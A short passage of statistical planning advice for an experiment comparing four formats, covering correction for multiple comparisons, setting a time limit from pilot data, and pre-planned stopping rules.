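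- The main outcome. Four formats make six pairs, and comparing each pair on accuracy, both error rates, d′ and time takes 30 tests. If the formats were identical, about 1.5 of these tests would still be significant on average. The plan should name one outcome and one pair of formats as the main test, and say how the researchers will correct for any others.
- The time limit. The experimenter should choose it from the pilot and leave the pilot data out of the main analysis.
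- The stopping rule. The simplest rule is to recruit a fixed number of judges and then stop. Researchers who test the results at five evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as they find p < 0.05, will find a difference between identical formats about 14% of the time. If they want the option of stopping early, they can plan the five tests in advance and require p < 0.016 at each.
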